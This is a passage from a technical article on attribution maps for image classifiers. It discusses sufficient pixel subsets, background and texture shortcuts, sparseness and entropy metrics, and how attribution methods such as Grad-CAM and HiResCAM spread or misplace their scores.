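More pixels help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Neighbouring pixels share the same shadow, blur and lighting, so their errors tend to be strongly correlated. The pixels of a single cue also disappear together, as all of a ruler's pixels do when the picture has no ruler. Having several independent cues protects a model, but the number of pixels in an attribution map is a poor measure of how many cues it uses. A thousand pixels of grass may provide fewer cues than a few dozen pixels on an ear and a paw.

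### Confident predictions from 5% of an image

Carter and colleagues look for small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction, which they call sufficient input subsets. On CIFAR-10, they start with the full image and try masking each pixel in turn, replacing it with the average value over all images. They permanently mask the pixel whose masking lowers the network's confidence least, and repeat with the remaining pixels until all are masked. They then restore pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches a threshold such as 99%.

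An ImageNet photograph prepared for the classifier Inception v3 has 89,401 pixels, so the same search would take about four billion runs of the network. They therefore ranked the pixels by a gradient and masked 100 at a time, which is much faster but can give larger subsets.

The CIFAR-10 subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an ImageNet photograph to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the subset lay mostly on the table and the edge of the plate.

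Many of the ImageNet pixel subsets clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. Some of this may come from the search method, because the gradient version also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search did not for most of the same networks.

People had trouble recognizing these subsets. Four participants classified subsets of the pixels in 100 CIFAR-10 images. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half, compared with about 94% for people who see full images. The networks were almost as accurate on the 5% subsets as on full images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

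They then trained new networks on only the selected pixels (5% of the total for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet), with the rest set to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network and dataset | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full images, tested on selected pixels | Trained and tested on selected pixels | Trained and tested on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
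| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 92.60 | 53.66 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.21 | 73.87 | 71.37 | 64.53 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.13 | 45.14 | 65.71 | 55.70 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that hold for new images from the same dataset. But these pixels were selected to preserve the prediction of a network that had processed the whole image, so their positions can reveal that prediction. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class.

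Another of Carter and colleagues' results suggests that something like this happened. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 scored 94.88%, higher than ResNet20 scores on full images. A ResNet18 trained on ResNet20's selection scored only 92.53%, well below its usual 95.17%. Each score is close to that of the network that selected the pixels. The new networks may largely have learned to predict the first network's output from the pixels it selected.

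Random pixels avoid this problem because their positions are unrelated to the class. Inception v3 still reached 64.53% accuracy on ImageNet with a random tenth of each photograph's pixels. Much of the information in a photograph is evidently redundant, so it is not surprising that small subsets can be enough.

### Why a small sufficient subset does not mean narrow reliance

A small sufficient subset shows that a model can make the same prediction from those pixels alone, but the model may still use the others when they are present. Imagine a classifier that counts how many of an image's 100 pixels look dog-like and outputs "dog" if the count is at least 10. In a clear photograph of a dog, all 100 pixels look dog-like. An attribution map of the count would be flat, with a diffusion index of 100, even though any 10 pixels are sufficient. Changing the output would require removing 91 pixels.

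A second classifier might use only 10 particular pixels and need all of them. Its smallest sufficient subset also has 10 pixels, but removing any one of them changes the answer. The two subsets are the same size, even though the first classifier is very robust and the second very fragile. To tell the classifiers apart, we have to remove pixels from the full image and see which are necessary. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) treats sufficiency and necessity as separate properties for this reason. Its sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, across three models.

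A network may also respond differently to an almost blank image than to a normal one. Carter and colleagues found that one ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified the same subsets with 25.8% accuracy. They infer that the two networks had learned different patterns, but the subsets could also partly reflect how each network responds to almost blank images.

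### Subset size and errors

If needing few pixels were a sign of unreliability, models that need fewer pixels should make more mistakes. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They ranked each image's pixels by their causal influence on the model's answer, then added them to a blank image in that order until the model gave its original label. The table shows the averages for each family of three models, with accuracy measured on 500 images.

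| Family | Sufficient subset (% of image) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 24.0 | 81.8 |
| ResNet | 14.0 | 83.3 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 88.5 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 6.5 | 88.8 |
| EVA | 6.3 | 89.3 |

The less accurate families needed more pixels. With only 500 images, the differences between the three best families are too small to matter, but their lead over Inception is clear. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the very small subsets indicate overfitting, and they call the large models myopic. They also acknowledge that a model can have a small subset only if it works well on mostly blank images. This ability is useful, and training can provide it. EVA, for example, learned partly from images with hidden patches.

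The two studies also disagree about errors within a single model, so a small subset is not a dependable warning of an error. In Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones. In all 15 of Kelly and colleagues' models, misclassified images had larger subsets, by an average of 2.6% of the image area. The studies' different definitions of a subset may explain this. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the label rank first. A wrong label often scores only slightly higher than the next one, so keeping it first may take more pixels.

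The best evidence in favour of spread comes from changing how the networks train. Carter and colleagues blanked a random fifth of the pixels in every image during both training and testing. ResNet18's pixel subsets grew, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 95.17% to 94.15%. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged versions of the test images, its accuracy rose from 75.08% to 80.35%. The other two networks improved by about six points on the damaged images.

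We would expect this if the training had forced the networks to use more cues. But blanking random pixels also damages images, so practice with imperfect images could explain the improvement even if the cues stayed the same. Averaging the outputs of five ResNet18s also enlarged the subsets and raised accuracy on the damaged images by about two points. This fits the formula for averages, because networks that rely on different pixels tend to make partly independent errors.

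### Many regions together, or any one of several

Models can also use several regions in different ways. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches. With the rest of the photograph blurred, each set had to preserve at least 90% of the probability that the model gives its chosen class for the full image. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted how many of the reduced sets still preserved at least half of that probability.

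| Model | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Reduced sets that preserve half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 3 × 3 kernels, layer normalisation | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
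| ConvNeXt-T, 3 × 3 kernels, batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

Jiang and colleagues call transformers such as Swin-T compositional. These models build confidence from many patches together, and losing one patch lowers it only a little. The newer ResNet50 is more disjunctive. Any of several small combinations of patches is enough, but the model's confidence drops quickly when a combination is incomplete. Both kinds of model can recognize a partly hidden object. Jiang and colleagues think compositional models may be harder to fool, but say they lack the evidence to settle which kind is better.

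The two versions of ConvNeXt-T differ only in how they rescale their internal values. One uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map separately, and the other uses layer normalisation, which rescales the feature maps together. Both versions have the same number of minimal sets, and the sets are almost the same size, but the version with layer normalisation tolerates more than four times as many incomplete sets. The size of a sufficient set is therefore little help in predicting what happens when part of it is missing.

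An attribution map does not show this either. Suppose a bird's head and tail each receive a score of 0.45. The model may need both parts, or either may be enough. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders of adding the parts, produces the same map in both cases. But covering the tail would ruin the prediction if the model needs both parts, and leave it unchanged if either is enough.

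Finding only one sufficient region can be just as misleading. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that about 30% of ImageNet photographs had more than one sufficient region, even when the regions could share at most one patch. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the sufficient regions include part of the racket, and each gets a confidence of about 0.23. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, which gets 0.25. A search that stopped at the first region could have missed this shortcut.

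### Shortcuts that cover much of the image

Many shortcuts are large, but the argument for spread assumes they are small. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists texture, backgrounds, objects that often appear together and artifacts of the recording equipment as well-known shortcuts. A texture or a background can fill most of a photograph.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The photographs were grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so guessing would give 11% accuracy. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40% to 50%.

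To test whether normally trained networks use this information, they compared objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Pasting affects both sets equally, so the difference in accuracy comes from the content of the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. An attribution map that extends over the grass and sky may therefore be wide because the model relies on a background that can change from one photograph to the next.

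Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs. Backgrounds are useful evidence until their correlation with the objects breaks. More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they tended to lose less accuracy when the background didn't match the object. A model can draw on more of the image without becoming fragile, provided that it gives the object enough weight.

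Networks may even rely more on a cue because it is large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger shape. It could still rely more on a larger circle when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Every pixel of the circle repeats the same information (r = 1 in the formula above), so the additional pixels do not reduce the error.

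They found the same tendency in photographs of birds on land and water. When the background pointed to the wrong bird, shrinking the background's area made the network more accurate. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a two-layer network with ReLU units favours the larger of two equally predictive cues, while a linear network does not.

Some shortcuts have no particular location in the image. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that both convolutional networks and transformers rely on certain frequency patterns, which mostly correspond to textures. These patterns can still work on unfamiliar images that preserve texture, but they fail on renditions of the same objects that don't. A test on new photographs could therefore make such a model look reliable.

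### When the right evidence is small

In medical images, the correct evidence may be a lesion that covers only a tiny part of the scan. Suppose that a scan has 10,000 pixels, each with independent noise of variance 1, and that the 25 pixels in the lesion also have a signal of 1. Averaging the lesion pixels gives a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. Averaging the whole scan gives a signal of 0.0025 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a ratio of 0.25. A model that weighted every pixel equally could hardly detect the lesion. Other parts of the scan may still be relevant, for instance for comparison with healthy tissue, but there is no reason for them to dominate the score.

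A medical classifier can also be right without using the lesion. *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes how models can exploit scanner artifacts, image borders and the surrounding anatomy, and still score well on test images from the same source. It uses "spatial collapse" for a model that predicts correctly from a summary of the whole scan, with little connection to the lesion's location. A narrow attribution map on the lesion would be reassuring if it were faithful, and a wide one would be a reason to investigate.

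Recent methods for finding shortcuts therefore examine both which regions matter and how many pixels do. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks them by attribution and compares the rankings across a dataset to determine whether a shortcut is local or diffuse. Its tests include chest X-rays and brain scans in which a patient's sex could act as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Reducing the influence of the regions it identified improved accuracy for the group of patients or images on which the model did worst.

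But comparisons across a whole dataset can hide differences between images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that shortcut regions can differ between groups of images. If each of four hospitals stamps its scans in a different corner, a model could rely on one small stamp in each scan, but its average attribution map would highlight all four corners.

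## Why do many explanation benchmarks reward concentrated maps instead?

Researchers who grade explanations usually consider the reader first. Bhatt and colleagues argue that people cannot process a lot of information at once, so an explanation should contain only a few features. A map that spreads its scores over an entire scan may describe the model correctly but fail to show a doctor where to look.

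*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators all want explained in simple terms. If two of a model's 40 features account for almost the whole decision, the bank can name both in one sentence, which it cannot do if all 40 have similar scores.

Chalasani and colleagues also set a stricter requirement, calling an explanation sparse when irrelevant and weakly relevant features have negligible scores. They measure sparseness with the Gini coefficient, which can't show whether a map meets that requirement because it doesn't account for which features are relevant.

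### Two scores in common use

*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) classifies both Chalasani and colleagues' sparseness score (the Gini coefficient) and Bhatt and colleagues' complexity score (the entropy) as measures of "conciseness".

Sparseness and entropy are both part of Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists the toolkit's six categories of metrics: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Both scores belong to the complexity category. *BEExAI* (2024), another benchmark, rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1 and treats lower values as better. Munoz and colleagues apply the same convention to whole models, counting a model as easier to explain if a few features hold most of the importance.

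It is easy to improve either score without learning anything about the model. Squaring every value in the four-pixel map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises its Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.69, although the pixels keep the same order. A large map of random numbers between 0 and 1 has a Gini coefficient of about 0.33. Raising each number to the tenth power increases the coefficient to 0.83, even though the map is still random.

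Bhatt and colleagues proposed two algorithms that combine several maps of the same prediction to lower entropy. One moves step by step between the individual maps and their average, accepting a step only if it reduces the entropy. The result is never more complex than the simplest original map. But the algorithm does not query the model while combining the maps, so the result may be less faithful than the originals.

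### How adversarial training narrows a map

Chalasani and colleagues changed the network instead of the map. An adversarial attack causes a network to misclassify an image by making tiny changes to it, often invisible to people. Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks by altering each training image in the most damaging way possible without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε.

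They worked out the effect for a one-layer model, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and predicts the label y, either +1 or −1, from the sum. The most damaging change shifts every feature by the full ε against the correct label:

δᵢ = −y × sign(wᵢ) × ε

This lowers the score for the correct label by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, so every weight has a cost, even on a helpful feature. Let aᵢ be the average of y × xᵢ after centring, which measures how strongly feature i goes together with the label. Suppose the feature is independent of the others once the label is known, and its weight has the right sign. In one training step, the size of the weight then grows on average by at most

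c × (aᵢ − ε)

where c is never negative and depends on the loss function. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 can keep growing, while the limit for a feature of strength 0.02 is −0.08c, so its weight shrinks towards zero. The integrated-gradients score of a feature in such a model is proportional to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ, where x′ᵢ is its baseline value. Features that lose their weight therefore disappear from the map.

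The weak features were still useful. Suppose 10,000 pixels each carry a signal of 0.02 and independent noise of variance 1. Their average has a signal of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.1 against the signal changes the average signal to −0.08, no matter how many pixels there are. Averaging many weak pixels reduces independent noise but does not reduce a shift that is the same in every pixel. Whether the wide or the narrow model is better therefore depends on which of these it will face.

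Chalasani and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to deep networks by training convolutional networks on three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They also trained one-layer models on two tabular datasets, one about mushrooms and one about spam email. For comparison, they trained models with L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The table shows the changes relative to ordinary training, with integrated gradients as the attribution method.

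| Dataset | Adversarial training: gain in Gini | Adversarial training: accuracy lost (points) | L1 penalty: gain in Gini | L1 penalty: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the image datasets, adversarial training concentrated the maps far more than the L1 penalty did. A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, gave similar gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (0.06 and 0.08). On the tabular datasets, the two kinds of training had nearly the same effect, as expected for one-layer models, where small weights lead directly to small scores. Chalasani and colleagues describe little or no drop in performance, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but hardly for Fashion-MNIST.

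### A different model, with a different map

A 0.06 increase in the Gini coefficient lowers the diffusion index by 6 points. Gu and Dong would have taken this as a sign that the network uses less information, while Chalasani and colleagues present it as an improvement in the explanation.

The concentrated and wide maps explain different networks, so the experiment does not show that the concentrated maps are better explanations. In the one-layer case, integrated gradients gives each feature's exact share of the weighted sum for both models, so the ordinary model's wide map is as faithful as the adversarially trained model's narrow one. The ordinary model uses many weak features, so a narrower map of it would be wrong.

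Accuracy fell on all five datasets, so the results do not show a better model in that sense either. Adversarial training is meant to make a model resist attack, and a developer may reasonably accept lower accuracy for that. The study does support the claim that training can make a model easier to summarise. For one-layer models with common loss functions, Chalasani and colleagues also proved that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on how much the integrated-gradients scores can change when the input changes slightly. Such a model's explanations are therefore more stable as well as shorter.

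### Standard and robust versions of CLIP

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar comparison on a much larger network. Bok and colleagues tried to work out from a brain scan which picture a person was looking at. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which represents each picture as a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a linear decoder to predict this embedding from the scan, then repeated the experiment with versions of CLIP that had been adversarially trained using two methods, TeCoA and FARE.

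The attribution maps measure how much worse the picture's embedding matches the one predicted from the scan when patches of the picture between 3 and 65 pixels wide are covered. The table gives the maps' Gini coefficient and their entropy as a share of its maximum, both averaged over four participants. The last two columns show how often the decoder ranked the right picture first on two collections of brain scans, NSD (the source of the maps) and GOD. The number after each method's name is the size of the attack used in training, in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

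| Version of CLIP | Gini coefficient | Entropy (share of maximum) | Right picture first, NSD (%) | Right picture first, GOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.234 | 0.991 | 20 | 29 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.236 | 0.990 | 27 | 42 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.247 | 0.989 | 30 | 52 |
| FARE-2 | 0.252 | 0.989 | 30 | 34 |
| FARE-4 | 0.266 | 0.987 | 33 | 37 |

The robust versions have more concentrated maps, in line with Chalasani and colleagues, but the difference is tiny. On a map of 10,000 pixels, these entropies would correspond to about 9,200 equally important pixels for standard CLIP and 8,900 for FARE-4. The method probably contributes to this, since covering patches up to 65 pixels wide spreads the scores over large areas. The maps also differ much more between images than between networks. For one participant, the Gini coefficient of standard CLIP's maps ranged from 0.08 to 0.42.

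Bok and colleagues conclude that overall diffusion does not distinguish the models. On NSD, accuracy rises with concentration, as measured by the Gini coefficient, but TeCoA-2 gained seven points over standard CLIP with almost no change in concentration. On GOD, both TeCoA versions beat both FARE versions, although TeCoA's NSD maps are wider.

The location of the scores changed far more than their spread. When Bok and colleagues compared the top 1% of pixels from standard CLIP and from a robust version, less than a tenth of the pixels in either set appeared in both. The networks apparently relied on different parts of the picture, although their Gini coefficients were nearly identical. Merging neighbouring pixels into larger blocks, however, lowered the entropy of the robust versions' maps but left that of standard CLIP's maps fairly stable.

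### When the class fills the image

Concentration makes sense as a standard when the evidence covers a small part of the image, as it often does in a photograph of a single object. But in a satellite image, a label such as "forest" or "agricultural land" can apply to nearly every pixel, and there may be no background.

Klotz and colleagues compared two maps that explain a network's label "forest" for an image that is almost entirely forest. Occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the fall in the network's confidence, produced a map that highlighted the forest evenly and had a sparseness of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation put most of the score on a small area, and its map had a sparseness of 0.47. A benchmark that rewards sparseness would therefore rank the second map far above the first. Klotz and colleagues call the second map "compact but misleading" and say the even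 map is easy to interpret although it includes most of the pixels.

If a map gives every pixel of an object the same score and every other pixel zero, its sparseness, as measured by the Gini coefficient, is 1 minus the object's share of the image. A perfect map of a pond covering 5% of the image would have a sparseness of 0.95, and a perfect map of a forest covering 92% would have 0.08. When the size of the object varies, sparseness largely measures that size.

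The example is less conclusive about which map is faithful. Klotz and colleagues call the narrow map misleading because the forest covers the whole image, but the network may have recognised the forest from one small patch. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a small region sometimes provides all the information a classifier needs. The example does show that a map's sparseness alone cannot establish whether it is faithful.

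In their wider comparison of five attribution methods on three satellite datasets, the simplest method depended on which of the two complexity scores was used. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal responses to the image and to a baseline, had the highest sparseness on all three datasets, up to 0.71. By entropy, a different method came first on each dataset, and DeepLIFT never did. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the second-highest average sparseness but the worst average entropy score.

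Klotz and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves by adding noise to the images or the networks. They checked whether a metric's results stayed the same when the noise left the predicted class unchanged, and got worse when the noise changed it. On a combined scale where 1 is ideal, sparseness averaged 0.57 and entropy 0.63. Both responded too little to noise that changed the predicted class.

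They recommend testing the metrics on the data at hand first, then using the reliable ones to choose an explanation method. They consider complexity scores unreliable for classes that cover a large area. Robustness metrics, which measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, did best, with averages of 0.79 and 0.68. But reliability in this test means that a metric behaves consistently, and a consistent metric can still give a worthless map a high score. On two of the three datasets, purely random maps beat every real method on one of the two robustness metrics.

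### Do people learn more from simpler maps?

The case for concentrated maps rests on a claim about people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested it directly with 1,150 participants recruited online. The study was based on the idea that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw an attribution map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. Withholding the maps matters because participants could otherwise use them to guess the answers without having learned anything about the model. One control group saw maps unrelated to the model.

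In the first of three tasks, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. The table shows the accuracy of participants who saw maps divided by that of people who saw none, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped.

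| Attribution method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

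Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies. In the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues asked whether simpler maps had helped more. They measured a map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG. On the huskies, the link between simplicity and usefulness was strong, and the simplest maps were the most useful. On the leaves the result was inconclusive, and on the foxes the maps had not helped. Over all three tasks, they found at most a weak link, too weak to account for the failure on the foxes.

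Even the husky result supports sparseness only weakly. It compares only six methods, which differ in many ways besides complexity. A map's file size and its Gini coefficient also measure different things. A smooth patch over half the image compresses very well but is not sparse, while a few hundred isolated dots are sparse but compress poorly. The husky model relied on the background, so a broad, simple patch may have been what people needed. On the leaves, where the evidence was in details such as veins and edges, the fine-grained plain gradient went from joint last to joint first.

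Maps that scored higher on the pixel-removal measure of faithfulness used by Colin and colleagues were not more useful either. The content of the highlighted regions was a better predictor, because the maps did not help when these regions looked alike in both classes. A map can show that a model relies on a fox's ear, but not whether it uses the ear's shape, colour or size. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) concludes more broadly that attribution maps are enough to reveal biases in simple settings but are little help to people in complex ones. All the participants came from the general public, so experts might benefit from different maps.

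### What sparseness can measure

More narrowly, sparseness can indicate how few features a summary of the map would need to mention. This is useful for a loan decision, where each feature has a name and a customer has to read the list. It is less useful for images, because people see regions and objects rather than single pixels.

Even for named features, a shorter explanation is better only if it leaves out nothing important. For the function min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients credited only x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method split the credit equally. Someone who saw only the sparser explanation might expect raising x₁ alone from zero to increase the output, but the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises too.

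## How much of the spread comes from the attribution method?

The same network can have a wide or a narrow map depending on the attribution method, and the spread often varies more between methods than between networks. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) applied six methods to six ImageNet classifiers and calculated the Gini coefficient of the maps. The coefficient varied by 0.20 to 0.31 between methods for any one network, but by only 0.04 to 0.14 between networks for any one method. The table shows the results for three of the networks, converted to the diffusion index (DI).

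| Method | ResNet101 | EVA-02 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 40.0 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.1 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 27.0 | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| ERIG | 25.3 | 20.2 | 15.9 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 19.6 | 20.8 | 18.1 |
| IDGI | 16.5 | 11.5 | 7.0 |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image. The other five methods follow a path from a baseline to the image. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy, guided integrated gradients chooses a path that avoids steep gradients, and IDGI divides the change in output at each step in proportion to the squared gradients. Myana and colleagues propose the ERIG method.

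The choice of method can also reverse how two networks rank by spread. EVA-02 has wider maps than ResNet101 under integrated gradients (35.0 against 30.1) but narrower ones under IDGI (11.5 against 16.5).

In ERIG, the user can even set the width directly. At each step k along the path, the output changes by δfₖ, and ERIG divides this change among the pixels:

score of pixel i = Σₖ wᵢₖ × δfₖ, where wᵢₖ = exp(gᵢₖ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼₖ²/τ)

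Here gᵢₖ is the gradient at pixel i in step k, and the user chooses the number τ. If two pixels have squared gradients of 4 and 1, the stronger pixel gets 95% of the change at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 3 and 51% at τ = 100. The weights always add up to 1, so the scores satisfy completeness for any τ. Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3 because it worked well on several networks.

Some differences between methods are legitimate. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, points out that related methods serve different purposes. Grad-CAM shows which feature maps support a class score, while Finer-CAM finds regions that distinguish the class from its closest alternatives. For a photograph of a bird, a map of the whole body and a map of one wing marking could both be right. To show that a method marks too much, we need a network that provably ignores part of the image.

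### A network with no access to the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built such a network from VGG16. Its last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 feature maps, and a dense layer then multiplies the value at each position by a separate weight. They set the weights for the bottom nine rows to zero and kept them there throughout training. Units in the top five rows still respond to pixels somewhat further down, because their receptive fields extend beyond their own positions, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) cannot affect the output.

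The network is still a realistic classifier. On ImageNet, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.0% of the images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

The researchers made two sets of 100 test images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the pictures to fit.

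They then measured how strongly each map marks the unseen part:

μ = √(sum of squared scores in the bottom 54 rows) / √(sum of all squared scores)

The table gives the average of μ × 100 for eight CAM (class activation mapping) methods, which all build their maps from a network's feature maps.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
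| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A μ of 0.227 means that the unseen part holds about 5% of the squared scores, so these figures are not percentages of the total attribution. A uniform map would score 49 on the table's scale. Grad-CAM scores lower, so it marks the unseen part less strongly than the rest, while EigenCAM scores higher. EigenCAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without using gradients, so the masked weights never enter its calculation.

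Grad-CAM's error comes from its averaging step, which gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. Suppose a feature map responds to fur with a strength of 3 at both the top and bottom of the image, and the dense layer multiplies the top value by 2 and the bottom value by 0. The top contributes 6 to the class score and the bottom contributes nothing. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1 and gives both places a score of 3, so the DI for these two positions is 100 instead of the correct 50.

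HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leaves out the averaging and uses the gradient at each position:

score at position (i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ × Aᵏᵢⱼ)

In the example, this gives the correct 6 and 0. Draelos and Carin proved that if a network has only one dense layer after its last convolutional layer, the terms in this sum are exactly the ones the network adds to get its class score. The masked VGG has three dense layers, so the proof does not cover it. But the gradient is zero at every masked position, so HiResCAM gives those positions a score of zero.

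Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about Grad-CAM in an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one dense layer. The filters and weights are random, except that the weights for the lower half of the image are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at each position has a lower bound that grows with the brightness of the patch there and is zero only if the patch is completely black. The formula for this bound is the same in both halves of the image, although the network ignores the lower half. This is roughly because a sum with random weights is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves a positive average wherever the filters respond. The theorem does not apply after training, but the masked VGG experiment shows that the problem can persist.

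### HiResCAM's blank area

HiResCAM makes the opposite error on the same network. Its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is certain to have no influence. The pixels in between can affect the output through units higher up. HiResCAM places a unit's evidence at the unit's own position on the grid rather than at the pixels the unit responded to. A map that scores 0.0 in the table therefore has no false marks in the unseen part, but it can still be too narrow.

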